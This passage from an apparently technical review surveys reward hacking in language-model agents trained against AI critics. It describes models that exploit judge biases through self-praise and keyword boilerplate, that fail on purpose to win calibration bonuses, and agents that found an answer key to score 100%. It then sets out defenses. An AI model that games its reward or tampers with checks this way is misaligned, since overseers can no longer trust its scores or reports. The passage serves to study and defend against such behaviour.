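If a critic's errors are random, choosing from more plans makes the top score more misleading but doesn't make the chosen plan worse. A systematic bias, such as a preference for long plans, is more dangerous, because a wider search finds plans that score well because of the bias. *Decision System Engineering* cites earlier work in which picking the top-scoring attempt from larger and larger sets kept raising the score, while the true quality peaked and then fell.

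Reinforcement learning optimizes for the score much more strongly, because it trains the agent to produce high-scoring behavior more often. When this raises the score without improving the work, researchers call it reward hacking. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recounts that the idea predates language models.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained an agent built on Llama 3.2 3B to do simulated household chores. A critic trained on 10,000 of the agent's runs scored each action, and the agent learned to choose actions with higher scores. After 400 training steps, its success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the critic's score kept rising. Choudhury also trained several critics on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the agent began exploiting one of them, but their scores all rose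 together.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted a weakness, whereas in the previous experiment nobody knew in advance which one the agent would exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions or answer health questions, with a larger model as the judge. The judge's ordinary score measured quality, and a bonus rewarded an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for the model's own answer. In six of eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to earn the bonus while the ordinary score leveled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

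In separate tests on health questions, training without a planted bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The planted bonus was large and easy to earn, so these results don't show how quickly a model would find the subtler biases of an ordinary judge.

Models find weaknesses in critics even when nobody planted them. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained models using only the scores of critics that rate each step of a mathematical argument. The scores became nearly perfect while accuracy stagnated, and about 43% of the gain in score came from style. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one model learned to earn high scores with empty or nonsensical answers. Changing the critic's training stopped this, but the next model instead exploited the critic by putting its whole solution into one long step.

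An agent can exploit a judge even if nobody retrains the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that improved an agent by rewriting its prompt. The judge favored certain keywords, so the program had the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases that the researchers used to tune it, but only 52% of the time on the full set of 54.

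The experiment closest to planning had a better result. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against requirements that were drawn from a published paper and hidden from the planner. Early in training, the plans became much longer because a longer plan is likely to meet more requirements. The researchers therefore capped their length. Experts then preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals.

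This shows that training against a critic can produce plans that experts prefer, but nobody carried the plans out. In Si and colleagues' study, expert ratings of written ideas hardly predicted how well the ideas would work, so the plans they prefer may not lead to better research.

### When certain failure pays

Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts of its own success creates another loophole. The agent can make a perfect forecast by choosing a plan that is sure to fail and predicting a zero chance of success.

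Suppose an agent earns 1 for success, plus a bonus for calibration of *w* × (1 − squared error). As the derivation for training critics showed, an honest forecast earns the highest expected bonus. If the agent forecasts honestly and its chance of success is *p*, its expected reward is:

*p* + *w*(1 − *p*(1 − *p*))

The slope of this expression is 1 − *w* + 2*wp*. If *w* is at most 1, the slope is never negative, so a higher chance of success always earns a higher reward. If *w* is larger, the reward falls at first as *p* rises from zero.

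| Chance of success | Expected reward, *w* = 1 | Expected reward, *w* = 2 | Calibration bonus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.06 | 1.88 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

With a weight of 2, an agent with a 25% chance of completing a task would score higher by making sure it failed. Certain failure scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success, *p*, is below (*w* − 1)/*w*, where *w* is the weight.

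*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) proves that a weight of 1 favors giving the answer most likely to be correct with an honest forecast. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way on questions that required combining several documents had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%).

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested larger weights on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the model's accuracy after training.

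| Reward | Document questions, easy | Document questions, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Calibration weight 1 | 63% | 20% | 40% | 31% |
| Calibration weight 2 | 53% | 10% | 0% | 32% |
| Calibration only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a weight of 2, the model got almost every DeepMath problem wrong, easy or hard. On the document questions, it lost a larger share of its accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones, as the calculation predicts. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. But the same weight did no harm on BigMath, even on problems the model usually got wrong. The calculation shows which behavior the reward favors, but training may not find that behavior.

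The models in the last row would rate highly on calibration alone, since a model that always fails and predicts failure with certainty has a perfect Brier score. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) calls this shortcut "calibrated but wrong". To discourage it, the paper's method rewards correctness separately and penalizes a model for failing questions it used to get right every time.

A small weight may not be enough, because some training methods rescale rewards. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents built on Qwen3 a bonus for improving their predictions of what they would see next while doing household chores. The bonuses in one attempt could total at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing a chore. The agents still settled into situations where their predictions were almost always right, and they never finished a chore.

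The training method compared attempts at the same chore by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt failed, the rewards differed almost only in their bonuses. Bonuses of 0.01 and 0.03 become −1 and +1 after this step, and so do bonuses of 0.1 and 0.3, so cutting the bonus to a tenth of its size didn't help. Without the division, the agents succeeded 52% of the time, but they did about as well with no bonus.

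These agents predicted their surroundings, not their own success, so the result doesn't carry over directly to calibration bonuses. But Tan and colleagues trained their models without the division, so their experiment doesn't show that a weight of 1 would be safe with the division. Lin and colleagues' budget forecaster also shows the risk of relying on rewards alone. It often labeled every puzzle impossible unless they first trained it on examples.

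### Defenses

The most direct defense is to check the critic against later outcomes. In Choudhury's experiment, the problem showed up in the success rate but not in the critics' scores. Such checks take many runs, about 200 before and 200 after a fall in the success rate from 82% to 70% for an 80% chance of detecting it. Goel and colleagues note that research plans are slow and expensive to carry out, which is why they used a grader.

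The agent must also be unable to tamper with the check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that some agents found the answer key. Their runs scored 100% across six sets of tests, while honest runs scored 35% to 89%.

Another defense is to keep the critic out of training and use it only to choose among finished proposals. This limits how far an agent can adapt to the critic, although the winning proposal's score will still overstate its quality. It also gives up some of the critic's benefit. When Choudhury used the first critic only to pick the best of 16 proposed actions at each turn, the agent's success rate rose from 65% to 68%. Training the agent on that critic's scores, and stopping before they became misleading, raised it to 74%.

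Developers can also train against one judge and evaluate with another, as Goel and colleagues did with human experts and a panel of other models. This fails if the judges share a bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested their instruction-following models with a different AI judge, which scored the self-praising model higher (10.5) than the model trained without a planted bonus (8.5). On a stricter instruction-following test, the self-praising model scored 23.7 and the other model scored 33.3.

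Retraining the critic as the agent changes can also help. Choudhury did this in three rounds, each time collecting 10,000 new runs, training a new critic on them, and then training the agent while keeping it close to its previous version. The success rate rose from 65% to 74% in the first round, 86% in the second and 88% in the third. Within each round, the gains leveled off as the agent began to exploit the critic, and replacing the critic allowed further gains. This worked in a simulation, where every run had a recorded outcome. If a critic were blocking plans in real work, the new runs would also need to include some it would have rejected, or its replacement could have the same blind spots.
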